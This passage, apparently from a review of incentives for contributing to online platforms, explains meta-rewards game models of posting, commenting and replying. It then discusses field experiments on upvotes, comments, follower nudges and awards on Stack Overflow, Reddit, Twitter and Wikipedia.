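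Hiding posts can also work by changing what readers see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022), volunteers installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen part of the group. Over six weeks, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were less toxic. Nobody had punished them, so this is evidence that toxicity spreads from reader to reader.

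The same people also spent less time on the three platforms, looked at fewer posts and advertisements, and moved some of their time to other sites. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxic posts make people curious. A company that depends on advertising therefore loses money by hiding such posts, and is likely to punish harmful posting less than its users would want. The institutions in the models of institutional punishment above have no such conflict of interest.

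Bans remove the poster along with the posts, but a banned user can open a new account or go elsewhere. According to research reviewed in *Who, Why, and How* (2026), banning or restricting whole communities often moves harmful behaviour to other places instead of ending it. Removing individual posts can make people post less, switch to coded language or, in some cases, engage more with extreme material. Explaining why a post was removed can encourage the user to keep posting, but it is unclear whether such users have accepted the rule or only learned to get round it.

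## Rewards from other users, and rewards for giving them

Rewards avoid the problem that penalties have with silent users, because people can like or comment on a post and give nothing to those who never post. But commenting takes effort too, and a user who enjoys a busy site would rather let others encourage the people who post. Someone who posts but never comments is therefore a second-order free rider, like the contributor who left the fining to others.

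Toriumi and colleagues have written a series of papers on one possible solution, which is to also reward the people who comment. They call this the meta-rewards game.

### A post, a comment and a reply

The game has three steps:

1. Each user decides whether to post.
2. The other users decide whether to comment on each post. A comment is a first-order reward, because it rewards a contribution.
3. The poster decides whether to reply to each comment. A reply is a second-order reward (a "meta-reward"), because it rewards someone for giving a reward.

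Two numbers determine the payoffs. The cost-effect ratio, μ (mu), is what an action is worth to its receiver divided by its cost to the giver. The step factor, δ (delta), is the cost of an action divided by the cost of the action one step earlier. If posting costs 1, μ is 2 and δ is 0.8, the payoffs are:

| Action | Cost to the giver | Value to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Post | 1 | 2 (to each other user) |
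| Comment | 0.8 | 1.6 (to the poster) |
| Reply | 0.64 | 1.28 (to the commenter) |

A poster breaks even with 1 / 1.6 = 0.625 comments per post, which on a site with 20 users requires each of the other 19 to comment on about 3% of posts. Commenting is harder to sustain. A commenter loses 0.8 per comment and gains 1.28 per reply, so they come out ahead only if posters reply to more than 62.5% of comments.

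Replying lowers the poster's payoff by 0.64 and gives them nothing in return, so selfish users who play the game once never reply. If they foresee this, they don't comment either, so nobody posts.

Suppose, though, that 19 of the 20 users do everything: they post, comment on every post and reply to every comment. The last user's payoff is then:

| What the last user does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Only reads | 38.0 |
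| Posts | 67.4 |
| Posts and comments | 76.5 |
| Posts, comments and replies | 64.4 |

With these rewards, reading without posting is by far the worst choice, so posts no longer have a free-rider problem. Replies now have one, because each user does best by posting and commenting without replying. If everyone does that, comments get no replies and are no longer worth writing.

In some versions of the game, anyone can reward a commenter, as when users like each other's comments. A comment is then worth posting if each of the 19 people who could reward it does so about 3% of the time. That is much easier to achieve than a 62.5% reply rate from one person, but the people who give these likes still get nothing for them.

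Making replies more valuable helps only up to a point. *Influence of Payoff in Meta-Rewards Game* (Toriumi, Yamamoto and Okada, 2014) concludes that a reply should be worth more than it costs, but not much more than a comment is worth. This may be because users do well mainly by commenting when replies are very valuable, so it matters less whether they post.

### Which incentives can last

Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation*, worked out mathematically which combinations of rewards and punishments can keep people contributing. They simplified the contribution so that one person decides whether to give up 1 unit of payoff to help one other person, instead of posting for everyone. A third person can then reward or punish the first, and a fourth can reward or punish the third. The model draws these four people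 at random from a very large population, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread.

The population contains three types of people:

- supporters, who contribute and also give incentives to others;
- second-order free riders, who contribute but give no incentives;
- free riders, who do neither.

There are 24 possible incentive systems. A system can have no rewards for contributors, or it can have such rewards and either leave it at that, reward the people who give them, fine the people who don't, or do both. That makes five options for rewards. There are five matching options for punishing free riders, so there are 25 combinations, one of which has no incentives at all. The other 24 fall into three groups:

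| Incentive system | Number of systems | Can it keep everyone contributing? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards contributors, but gives nobody a reason to hand out the rewards | 5 | Never |
| Punishes free riders and has no rewards for contributors | 4 | Only until the punishers drift away |
| Rewards contributors, and also rewards those who do the rewarding, fines those who don't, or both | 15 | Yes, if μ is high enough and enough people are already supporters |

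In the five systems that always fail, supporters give up some of their payoff to reward contributors and second-order free riders don't, yet both receive the same rewards for contributing. Supporters therefore die out, the rewards disappear with them, and free riders take over. Four of these systems also punish free riders, but they still fail because, once everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish and giving rewards reduces supporters' payoffs the most.

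Systems that only punish can become vulnerable to free riders by chance. When everyone contributes, nobody is punished, so people who are willing to punish earn exactly as much as people who would never do so. Their share of the population can then rise or fall at random, which biologists call neutral drift. With μ at 2 and δ at 0.8, a free rider saves 1 and risks a fine of 1.6. The fine deters free riding only while more than 62.5% of people are willing to impose it. If the share of punishers drifts below that, free riders can spread.

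The 15 systems that can last differ in how much a reward or fine has to be worth:

| How the system encourages people to reward contributors | Condition | Minimum μ when δ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards those who do | μ > 1 + 1/δ | 2.25 |
| Fines those who don't | μ > 1/δ | 1.25 |
| Does both, and also punishes free riders | μ > (1 + δ)/2δ | 1.125 |

When μ is 2, the system that uses only rewards fails. In a population of supporters, each spends 0.8 on rewarding a contributor and 0.64 on rewarding another supporter, and gets back 1.28. A supporter who stopped giving incentives would be 0.16 better off. If μ rises to 2.5, each supporter gets back 1.6 and is 0.16 better off giving incentives than not. Social media sites rely mostly on rewards, so they face the strictest of these conditions.

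Even when the condition holds, supporters spread only if they are already common. If μ is 3, δ is 0.8 and everyone else is a free rider, supporters must make up at least about 46% of the population. This threshold falls to 26% when μ is 5 and to 6% when μ is 20. It would therefore be hard to get a new site going unless its rewards are worth many times what they cost to give.

Okada and colleagues also argue that when μ is large, rewarding the rewarders can work with fewer supporters than fining people who don't reward. This is true, but the difference is tiny in this example, where rewarding needs 45.8% supporters and fining needs 46.5%. The comparison also assumes no second-order free riders. If all the non-supporters are second-order free riders and μ is 3, rewarding needs more supporters than fining, at 62.5% against 56%.

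### Simulating a workplace

A year later, Toriumi and colleagues simulated all 25 combinations, including the one without incentives, for groupware with 20 users. Each user has one probability of posting and another of responding to what others do. Responding means giving whatever rewards and punishments the system allows. After each round, users revise their probabilities by combining those of two others. Users with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, and a 1% mutation rate adds random changes. They tried 231 combinations of μ (from 0 to 2) and δ (from 0 to 1), and ran each 100 times for 1,000 rounds.

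With rewards for posters alone, the average probability of posting was only 0.140 at the end, even at the best settings. It reached 0.985 in the system with Axelrod's structure, where people are fined for not posting and for failing to punish those who don't post.

Adding rewards for posters to that second system made it stop working. The same happened to two other systems that had worked, one that rewarded punishers and one that both rewarded punishers and fined people who didn't punish. Toriumi and colleagues traced one run of the last system with the added rewards, setting μ to 2 and δ to 1. At first about half of the users weren't posting. Those who punished them earned rewards and avoided fines, so punishing spread, and then posting did too. But once everyone was posting, there was nobody left to punish, and a user who responded to everything had to reward 19 posters at a cost of 1 each,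 with nothing in return. From about the 50th round, users responded less and less. Eventually nobody punished users who stopped posting, and posting collapsed.

This matches the mathematical analysis, and it means a reward for posting can do harm if nobody has a reason to give it. But the harm depends on giving the reward lowering the giver's payoff. Clicking a like button lowers it by far less than 1, and users might not notice the loss.

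The two papers disagree about systems that only punish, which Okada and colleagues found unstable. Random mutation probably explains most of the difference. In the mathematical model, free riders can disappear completely, and then nothing stops punishers from drifting away. In the simulation, mutation keeps producing users who sometimes don't post. Suppose that μ is 2, δ is 0.7 and one of the 20 users doesn't post. Punishing that user lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.7, but somebody who fails to punish can get a fine of 0.98 from each of 18 others, or 17.6 in all. A single free rider therefore gives punishers a large advantage again, and free riders appear often enough to stop the drift.

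Run length, which mattered a lot for Axelrod's rule, is a less likely explanation. Toriumi and colleagues ran their simulation for a million rounds at one setting and judged that 1,000 were enough. The users in their model also see everything that others do, so they notice when someone fails to punish, whereas in Axelrod's model this could go unnoticed.

The simulation is more realistic on this point, since a real site always has some newcomers who haven't posted. But both papers assume that somebody can fine people for not posting. Toriumi and colleagues think this is possible in a workplace but unrealistic on social media.

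The papers also seem to disagree about systems that reward the rewarders. In the mathematical model, using only rewards requires μ to be above 2 even when δ is 1. The simulation never sets μ above 2, yet systems with second-order rewards kept the probability of posting above 0.9 in more than a quarter of the settings. This could be because more people respond to each comment in the simulation than in the mathematical model, where only one person does. If 18 people each reward a comment when μ is 2 and δ is 0.8, its author receives 18 × 1.28 = 23.0. Rewarding one comment by each of those 18 people costs the author 18 × 0.64 = 11.5, which leaves more than enough to cover the 0.8 cost of the author's own comment. Commenting is therefore much easier to sustain when many people can see and like each comment than when only its recipient will respond.

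### Do people who reward posters also reward commenters?

Both models make the linkage assumption, that the same people give first-order and second-order incentives. Supporters give both by definition, and each user in the groupware simulation has a single probability for both. The assumption is convenient because it rules out the user in the earlier table who posts and comments but never replies, and who does better than anyone else. Without it, such users would spread and the replies would stop.

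Axelrod made the same assumption about punishment. Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, tested it in three experiments in which people played a cooperative game and could then reward and punish one another. Participants supported those who had rewarded cooperators, either by rewarding them or by punishing people who hadn't given rewards. But they did not reward those who had punished free riders or punish those who hadn't, and they didn't even approve of punishers more than non-punishers.

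This result supports models of comments and replies but counts against the system that scored 0.985 in the groupware simulation. That system works only if people punish those who fail to punish, and the participants wouldn't do that. Toriumi and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence for the linkage assumption, but the experiments support it only for rewards.

Even for rewards, the models have to assume that nearly everyone who comments also replies, and keeps replying when they would do better not to. A general willingness to reward people who reward others is not enough, because if some people comment and reply while others only comment, those who only comment do better, and in these models they will spread.

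Okada and colleagues also consider a different link, under which everyone who contributes also gives first-order incentives, so on a platform everyone who posts would also comment. There are then no second-order free riders, and comments alone can sustain posting if μ is above 1 + 1/δ. For example, with μ at 2.5 and δ at 0.8, the recipient of a comment gains 2 and the giver loses 0.8. Someone who gives one comment and gets one back gains 1.2, which makes up for what they lose by posting. The evidence for this link is mixed, since some experiments that Okada and colleagues cite found that cooperative people punish more, while others found no correlation.

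People who comment without posting don't fit this link, and Okada and colleagues' three types leave them out, but they may matter a lot. *Effects of Controllable Facilitators on Social Media* (Toriumi, Yamamoto and Okada, 2013) added users whose behaviour the researchers controlled to a simulated site. Adding users who always posted and rewarded other posters encouraged posting, but adding users who rewarded posters without posting themselves discouraged it.

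The second result is surprising, because in the 20-user example a single person who comments on everything makes posting worthwhile for everybody. Perhaps ordinary users copied the newcomers, who collected rewards for their comments without the effort of posting. If so, the result may come more from how simulated users learn than from anything that would happen on a real site.

### Letting commenters see who replies

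Toriumi, Yamamoto and Okada (2019), in *Effect of Visible Meta-Rewards on Consumer Generated Media*, call the linkage assumption "unnatural" and drop it. Each user in their new model has three separate probabilities, for posting, commenting and replying, and only the author of a post can reply to the comments on it. The model has three versions, which differ in what people take into account before they comment:

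- nothing;
- how often posters on the site reply on average;
- how often this particular poster replies.

With μ at 2 and δ at 0.8, posting in the first two versions rose at first, because there were still some comments, and then collapsed. Replying lowered a poster's payoff, so replies became rare, and commenting then stopped being worthwhile too. In the third version, replying spread first, then commenting, and posting stayed high.

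Knowing only the site's average reply rate doesn't give posters a reason to reply, because one poster has almost no effect on it. A poster who stops replying saves 0.64 per comment and still gets about as many comments. If users look at each poster's own record, a poster who stops replying loses the comments. Suppose each of the other 19 users comments with a probability equal to half the poster's reply rate. A poster who always replies then gets 9.5 comments on average and gains 0.96 from each after subtracting the 0.64 for replying, or 9.1 in total. A poster who replies half the time gains 6.1, and one who never replies gains nothing.

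Toriumi and colleagues then varied μ from 0 to 5 and δ from 0 to 1. Posting survived only in the third version, and only when μ was at least 1.4 and μ × δ was above about 1. This product equals the value of a reply divided by the cost of the comment it answers, so when it is below 1, commenting lowers the commenter's payoff even if every poster replies.

These results suggest that a site could display how often each user answers comments, which would be easy to do. But the model doesn't show that people would use this information, because the program forces its simulated users to respond to it, and in exact proportion.

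*Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* (Pal and Hilbe, 2022) addresses much of this objection with a more general model. One person decides whether to help another, who then decides whether to give a reward. With probability λ (lambda), the first person knows in advance how the second treats helpers, but is free to ignore it. The second person can reward only helpers, only people who refuse to help, everyone or no one. People learn by copying those who do better, and occasionally change their behavior at random.

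Helping and rewarding can be an equilibrium if

λ > cost of the reward / benefit of the help

On a site, the comment corresponds to the help and the reply to the reward. With the numbers used above, a poster who never replies saves 0.64 on each comment, but loses a comment worth 1.6 whenever the would-be commenter knows that the poster never replies. Replying is therefore better for the poster only if λ, the share of would-be commenters who know, is above 0.64 / 1.6 = 40%.

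In Pal and Hilbe's simulations of 100 people, the benefit of help was 4 and giving a reward reduced the giver's payoff by 1, so the threshold was 25%. People quickly learned both to help and to reward above this threshold, but learned neither below it. Pal and Hilbe didn't have to assume that people would pay attention to reputations, because doing so increased their payoffs. This makes the 2019 result more convincing, although their model doesn't include the original post.

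On a small site, such as a forum with fifty regulars, most members will have seen how the others treat comments, so they may already know who replies. On a site with millions of users, most commenters will be strangers to the poster, and λ could be close to zero unless the site displays who replies.

Some people also like replying. Pal and Hilbe consider this case by making the cost of a reward negative, so that the giver gains from it. In the three-step game, posters who enjoy replying would answer every comment regardless of their reputation, and everyone who comments on their posts would benefit from doing so. The models above probably exaggerate how fragile replies are, because they treat even a chat with a friendly stranger purely as a cost.

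### Cheaper comments, and support for commenters

Another way to sustain rewards is to make them take less effort to give. *Cooperation-dominant Situations in SNS-norms Game on Complex and Facebook Networks* (Hirahara, Toriumi and Sugawara, 2016) adapts the meta-rewards game to social networks. In this version, the SNS-norms game (for "social networking service"), users interact only with the people they are linked to, and the person most likely to answer a comment is the author of the post. Most users keep posting only if rewards are large compared with the costs of posting and commenting. Adding a response that takes less effort, such as a like button, made it easier to keep most users posting. The same happened on a network taken from a real site.

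Responses that take little effort could help, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that giving a like lowers the giver's payoff by 0.02 and raises the poster's by 0.3, while posting still lowers the poster's payoff by 1. Four likes are then enough to give the poster a net gain. A slight pleasure in clicking the button, or a slight hope of getting a like in return, is enough to offset the giver's loss. A comment is worth much more to the poster, but its author has to make up a loss of 0.8.

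Likes also make it easier to reward commenters. If acknowledging a comment takes 0.05 from the poster's payoff instead of 0.64, Pal and Hilbe's condition requires only about 3% of commenters to know the poster's habits, instead of 40%. Commenting is still worthwhile only if the acknowledgement is worth more than 0.8 to the commenter, and a like that everyone gives automatically may not be worth that much.

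A platform can also support commenters itself. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, studied whom an institution should support when people can already reward and punish each other. Their model has four types of people, who meet in pairs:

- plain cooperators;
- defectors, who don't cooperate;
- cooperators who also pay to punish defectors;
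- cooperators who also pay to reward other cooperators.

Without an institution, people who give rewards always do worse than cooperators who don't, whenever there is anyone to reward. Both receive the same rewards from others, but the givers lose some of their payoff by rewarding people, and they lose the most when everyone cooperates. First-order rewards failed for the same reason in Okada and colleagues' analysis.

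Nguyen and colleagues then let the institution add to the payoffs of any of the cooperating types. In simulations where people interacted with four neighbours on a grid, supporting those who punished or rewarded others greatly improved cooperation and total welfare. Supporting plain cooperators had little effect. Subsidising plain cooperators makes cooperating more attractive, but it also increases their advantage over the people whose rewards and punishments discourage defection.

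This suggests that a site short of posts should give some recognition to people who write helpful comments, not only to people who post. In the 20-user example, if posters reply half the time, a commenter gets back 0.64 on average and is 0.16 short of breaking even. Recognition from the site worth slightly more than 0.16 per comment would make up the difference. But the model only has people who cooperate or defect in pairs, so it can't show whether the extra comments would be any good. A site that rewards every comment would probably get many empty ones.

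Nguyen and colleagues also found that punishment by other people raised cooperation the most, while rewards from other people were better for welfare. A comment that lowers its writer's payoff by 0.8 and raises the recipient's by 1.6 increases their combined payoff by 0.8, even if it has no effect on future posts. A fine leaves both its giver and its receiver worse off, so it has to change behaviour to be worthwhile.

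### Trading comments with a few people

Users may not need replies if they comment on each other's posts. This is direct reciprocity, which means helping people who have helped you. If you comment on my post today and I comment on yours tomorrow, my comment rewards you as a reply would, and each of us gains 1.6 from the comment we receive and loses 0.8 by writing one.

With the same numbers as before, one such partner isn't quite enough to make posting worthwhile, because a user gains 0.8 from each exchange but gives up 1 to post. With two partners the user comes out 0.6 ahead, and with four, 2.2 ahead. A user who stops commenting on a partner's posts saves 0.8 each time but soon loses comments worth twice as much, so partners have reason to keep commenting even if nobody else rewards or punishes them.

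In simulations that add this kind of memory to the comment game, users read posts from everyone they are linked to but regularly comment on the posts of only a few, typically about four out of twenty. They contribute to a small circle and free ride on everyone else. Commenting on every post would take too much effort, but users who never commented would lose the comments that make posting worthwhile.

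In these simulations, when everyone is linked to everyone, reciprocity raises posting only a little, and periods of heavy posting tend to collapse. Users who comment generously on posts by people who never comment back give more than they get back, and free riders exploit them. Posting stays high and steady on networks of tight clusters, where a user's friends are mostly friends with each other. It is unclear why clusters help so much. Suri and Watts found no such advantage with real players, but their players couldn't reward particular people, since a contribution benefited all of a player's neighbours equally.

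A longer memory can let users who take without giving do well for longer. If users remember only the last round, they stop commenting on a partner's posts as soon as the partner stops commenting on theirs. If they remember the last ten rounds, they keep commenting long after the partner has stopped.

Trading comments resembles the trade in attention that Filippas and Horton described on Twitter. In both cases the public-goods problem shrinks because users have turned part of the public good into a private exchange. They post for the people who will respond, and everybody else can read the posts without giving anything in return.

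Reciprocity works less well where people don't meet again. Somebody who asks one question on a programming forum and leaves can't return the favour to whoever answers it, so any reward for the answerer has to come from other readers or from the site.

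## Field experiments on attention and recognition

The models of comments and replies assume that rewards from other users make people post more. Researchers can't confirm this just by watching a platform, because people who write good posts get more likes and may post often anyway. Several groups have therefore given out upvotes, comments or awards at random and compared the recipients' later behavior with everyone else's.

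These experiments test the meta-rewards game less directly than they seem to. In the game, people post because they expect comments on the post they are about to write. A comment on their last post gives them a reason to write another only if it changes what they expect or makes them want to give something back. Most of the experiments gave people one unexpected reward, so they measured these after-effects rather than how much people would post on a site where everyone could count on more comments.

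### Upvoting a question

Wachs and colleagues ran their experiment on Stack Overflow from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release sped up the site's decline. Each day, a script picked about 80 new questions at random to upvote and another 200 to leave alone. All of the 80 got one anonymous upvote within six hours of being posted, and half got a second about two hours after the first. No user entered the experiment twice, and the final sample had 22,856 people.

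An upvote takes one click and gives the asker 10 reputation points. That is a lot for most askers, since the median asker in the sample had 15.

| | No upvote, after 4 weeks | Upvoted, after 4 weeks | Increase at 4 weeks | Increase at 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% | 1.1% (could be chance) |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% | 6.4% |

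For every 1,000 people who got an upvote, the upvote led about 17 to ask another question and about 21 to answer one. First-time posters, who made up 30% of the sample, responded about as much as everyone else. A second upvote had no detectable further effect, but the experiment had at most a 30% chance of detecting the small differences one might expect between one vote and two.

In the game, an upvote on a question is a first-order reward and the next question is another post, so the result for asking weakly supports the basic assumption. The result for answering is more surprising, because an answer is a response to somebody else's post, and nothing in the game makes people who receive a reward more willing to respond to a stranger. Wachs and colleagues suggest that people who get help want to pass it on, start to feel like members of a community, or get into the habit of visiting the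 site. An effect that lasts twelve weeks fits membership or habit better than passing gratitude.

### The vote or the answer it attracts

An upvote on Stack Overflow also moves the question up the rankings, so more people see it and answer it. Among users whose questions had no answer at the start, an upvote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points. The upvoted users may therefore have come back because somebody had helped them, rather than because of the upvote itself.

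Wachs and colleagues estimate how much of the upvote's effect comes from the extra answers it attracts. In this group of 18,564 users, the upvote raised the chance of getting an answer by 7.9 points and the chance of asking again by 2.7 points. For extra answers to explain the whole effect, getting an answer would have to raise the chance of asking again by 2.7 / 7.9, or 34 points. But among people who got no upvote, those who received an answer were only 6.8 points more likely to ask again. Answers can therefore explain about 6.8 / 34 = 20% of the effect.

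The same calculation for answering other people's questions gives 65%, with a margin of error from 31% to 98%. Both figures are probably too high, because people who write clear questions are more likely to get answers and may also be keener users. The rest is the effect of the vote itself, including the reputation points and the notification that brings the user back to the site.

Upvotes had no detectable effect on people whose questions already had an answer, though they should have had one if the vote itself encourages people to ask again. Wachs and colleagues can rule out an effect of more than 5 points in this group, but the effect in the whole sample was only about 2 points, so the group was probably too small to show an effect of that size.

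### The questions that disappeared

Wachs and colleagues lost about a third of the questions they meant to follow, mostly because the questions were deleted. They lost 32.8% of questions with no upvote, 31.5% of those with one and 28.5% of those with two. Unanswered questions are more likely to be deleted, and upvotes attract answers. The upvoted group therefore includes some people whose questions would have been deleted without the vote, and these people may differ from the rest.

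The surplus is about 260 people, or 3.9% of the upvoted group. A standard worst-case check is to assume that all of them asked another question, and to remove them. The share of upvoted users who asked again then falls from 28.8% to about 26%, below the 27.1% for people with no upvote. The effect on answering disappears in the same way.

The two main results in the table fail this check, although Wachs and colleagues write that their results pass it. The result for people who got exactly one upvote does pass, and the result for a combined measure of asking or answering barely passes. The worst case is very pessimistic, though, since only 29% of the other upvoted users asked again. The effects are probably real, but they are less certain than their p-values suggest.

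### Rewarding people who respond

Jiang (2024), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, studied 12,182 Stack Overflow users, many of them new or not very active, and gave a randomly chosen part of the group one anonymous upvote on a recent answer. The experiment ran from August 2023 to January 2024, when people could already ask ChatGPT.

Those users were about 15% more likely to write another answer. They wrote about 6% more answers over three weeks, of similar quality, and the difference lasted for at least four months. They didn't ask more questions, but they wrote about 6% more comments on other people's posts and were 7% more likely to upvote something. They were also about 20% more likely to downvote something, so the reward made them more willing to punish others too.

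Reputation points unlock privileges on Stack Overflow, such as editing other people's posts, so some users may have answered more after an upvote to reach the next privilege. Jiang checked this by looking at users whom the upvote had just carried past a threshold, leaving them further from the next privilege. They still answered more, though the increase was slightly smaller than among users whom the upvote had brought closer to a privilege. In a model Jiang fitted to the data, removing social motives cuts contributions to 26% of their actual level, and removing the privileges cuts them to 84%. "Social" is broad here, covering status, altruism and the pleasure of helping.

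This experiment comes closest to testing whether second-order rewards work. An answer responds to a post, as a comment does in the game, and an upvote rewards the person who responded. The result fits the version of the game in which anyone can like a comment. But answers are also the main thing Stack Overflow offers its readers, so the upvote could equally count as a reward for contributing.

None of the experiments in this section tests the game's most important prediction, that commenters keep commenting because posters reply. A platform could easily test this by prompting a random half of posters to reply to comments on their posts, then tracking the commenters for a few weeks. If the commenters came back mainly to posters who had replied, they would be responding to each poster's record, as in Toriumi and colleagues' 2019 simulations. If they commented more on everyone's posts, replies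 would be working more like the upvotes on Stack Overflow.

Commenters may need more encouragement than posters. Trujillo (2022), in *Assessing Peer Award Diversification on Reddit*, counted the awards that users of 50 large Reddit forums bought for one another. In the first half of 2019, 3.2 per 1,000 posts received an award, compared with 0.9 per 1,000 comments. Reddit then introduced dozens of new awards, and a year later the rates were 6.9 for posts and 2.1 for comments.

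### The first few likes matter most

The data in *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) strongly contradict the meta-rewards game's assumption that the tenth comment on a post is worth as much to its author as the first. The study used data on two billion Reddit posts to compare how often people posted before and after their first hit, defined as a post with at least 21 upvotes, which put it in the top fifth of posts. People posted about once a month before the hit and about three times in the month after it. The increase was about the same for people who got just over 20 upvotes as for people who got more than 500.

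The pattern was similar on TikTok, where about 9,000 creators nearly tripled their output after a hit, and the size of the hit again made little difference. TikTok creators may hope to earn money from a large audience, a motive that hardly applies to anonymous Reddit users.

These hits were not assigned at random, and people often post in bursts, which give them more chances of a hit. Srinivasan rightly argues that a slow improvement in someone's posts couldn't produce a sudden jump that fades over the following weeks. But a burst of enthusiasm could, and the Reddit users had started to post slightly more in the two days before their hit.

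Srinivasan also ran an experiment with about 90,000 Reddit users. For 2% of them, a program used OpenAI's language models to write short, friendly comments on a new post and published them from over a thousand fake accounts. People who got three of these comments wrote about 15% more posts over the next week than people who got none. This is the most direct evidence for the first causal link in the game, that comments encourage posting.

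People who got six comments posted no more than usual. Diminishing returns alone wouldn't explain why six comments had less effect than three. Srinivasan found that when there were six, other users were more likely to downvote the comments, which also drew 61% more accusations of coming from bots, though such accusations were rare. Six quick compliments from strangers may look fake. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) describes a similar result on the Chinese platform Weibo, where comments from a program called CommentRobot drew other people into the discussion but didn't get users to post more overall. A comment may encourage the recipient only if they think a person has read the post.

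When comments have diminishing returns, how they are spread across posts matters much more than how many there are. In the earlier example, posting costs 1 and each comment is worth 1.6 to the poster, so 20 comments are worth 32 whoever gets them. If the first comment on a post is instead worth 1.6 and each further comment is worth half as much as the one before, 20 comments on 20 different posts are still worth 32 to the posters, but 20 comments on a single post are worth only 3.2.

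### Most people hardly respond

Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, studied 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely each reader was to like, share or answer them. For about two weeks, the experiment multiplied these scores by 16 for a randomly chosen third of the users, so that more people saw their tweets. The users didn't know. Mummalaneni and colleagues then measured what they did in the two weeks after the boost ended:

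| Average per user over two weeks | No boost | Effect of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Twitter | 589 | +6.0 (1.0%) |
| Tweets written | 38.3 | +0.7 (1.7%) |
| Likes given | 145 | +2.4 (1.7%) |
| Likes, retweets and replies given | 193 | +3.6 (1.9%) |

These effects are tiny, considering that the boost raised the average number of likes, retweets and replies per person from 269 to 724. But the median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra attention went to a small number of people, and at least half of the boosted users probably noticed no change.

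Dividing the extra minutes by the extra responses gives less than a second per response. Mummalaneni and colleagues also used a statistical method that lets the effect vary by user, which gives an average of about 8 seconds per response. A plausible reason for the gap is that the simple division mostly reflects popular users, who received most of the extra responses and for whom one more like makes little difference. The gap also shows how heavily the estimates for individual users depend on the method.

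One more response adds an estimated 2.4 minutes for the most responsive 1% of users and 0.12 minutes for everyone else. The responsive users tended to have older accounts and to use Twitter less regularly. The people who responded by writing more were mostly different from those who responded by liking more of other people's tweets.

An earlier experiment on Twitter also found that people differ. Toubia and Stephen added fake followers to randomly chosen accounts. People who enjoy having readers should post more when they gain followers, while people who post to build an audience, out of concern for their image, may post less once they have one. Toubia and Stephen found signs of both motives, and their model suggests that concern for image was stronger for most users.

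The average response to recognition can therefore hide large differences between users. If one user in a hundred responds strongly to recognition, doubling everyone's likes is a wasteful way to get more posts. A model that assumes every user values a comment equally will predict that nearly everyone starts posting once rewards reach a certain level, though most people might not change how much they post.

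The Twitter experiment provides some evidence on whether rewards can sustain themselves. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that each response a user receives leads them to give about 0.1 more responses to others. They call this a "virtuous cycle", but it dies out quickly. A hundred extra likes would lead to ten more, then one more, for a total of about 111. Rewards would sustain themselves only if each one led to at least one more.

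### Asking people to post

Followers can also encourage people before they post. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Social Nudges on User-Generated Content for Social Network Platforms*, ran an experiment with 993,676 people who made videos for a large social network. Followers could send these video makers a message saying they wanted to see more videos. For three days in September 2018, the platform delivered the messages to some video makers, chosen at random, and withheld them from the rest.

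People who received a message uploaded 13.2% more videos that day, 5.3% more the next day and 2.5% more the day after. The extra videos add up to about a fifth of a normal day's output. The quality of the videos didn't change. A second experiment the following week gave similar results.

A message of this kind tells the creator that somebody is waiting for the next video. It raises the reward the creator can expect rather than rewarding an earlier video, and in this respect the experiment is closer to the game's logic than the ones with upvotes. The effect was short-lived, which suggests that people need frequent reminders of their audience.

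People who received a message also sent 15.6% more of these messages to others on the same day. The effects were larger when the sender and recipient followed each other. In those cases, a message raised uploads by 17.4% and the number of messages passed on by 30%, compared with 9.4% and 2.9% when only the sender followed the recipient. This pattern resembles the small circles of regular commenters in the simulations of reciprocity, although people who follow each other may also differ from other users in ways that the experiment didn't control for.

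Zeng and colleagues found some evidence that messages from followers work better than similar messages from the platform. If so, a platform can't fully replace its users' encouragement with its own.

### Barnstars and Reddit Gold

Awards are rarer and more public than likes. The sociologists Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt gave awards called Barnstars to a random selection of Wikipedia's most productive editors. According to Wachs and colleagues, this raised the editors' output by 60%, and the effect lasted over 90 days. In another Wikipedia experiment, by the economist Jana Gallus, symbolic awards increased the share of editors who stayed active by about 20%.

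Restivo and van de Rijt later repeated their experiment with the most active 10% of editors. According to Zeng and colleagues, the top 1% worked more after receiving an award, but the rest didn't, and those between the 91st and 95th percentiles may even have become more likely to leave. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these editors didn't feel they had earned the award. In an experiment at NASA, recognition from colleagues had no effect on how much employees contributed to an internal crowdsourcing site, perhaps because the employees didn't see contributing as part of their real work.

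An award may therefore encourage people only if they think they deserve it and that the activity matters. Experience alone doesn't predict who will respond. Awards encouraged Wikipedia's most prolific editors but not slightly less prolific ones, while upvotes on answers worked best for people with little or moderate experience.

Gordon Burtch, Qinglai He and colleagues tested awards on Reddit in *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022). Over two months, they anonymously gave Reddit Gold to randomly chosen posts by 905 users on three forums where people publish stories. As Trujillo explains, Gold costs the giver money, and some Reddit awards give the recipient access to extra features. Recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often, and the effect was strongest among newer members.

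Their new stories were also more like the ones that had won the award. An earlier version of the same research, *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (Burtch, He and colleagues, 2019), calls recognition a "double-edged sword" for this reason. Readers of a horror-story forum may welcome more of what they liked. But if each story in the same style adds less than the one before, the number of stories can rise much faster than their total value to readers. The meta-rewards game can't represent this, because it treats every post as equally valuable and its users choose only whether to post.

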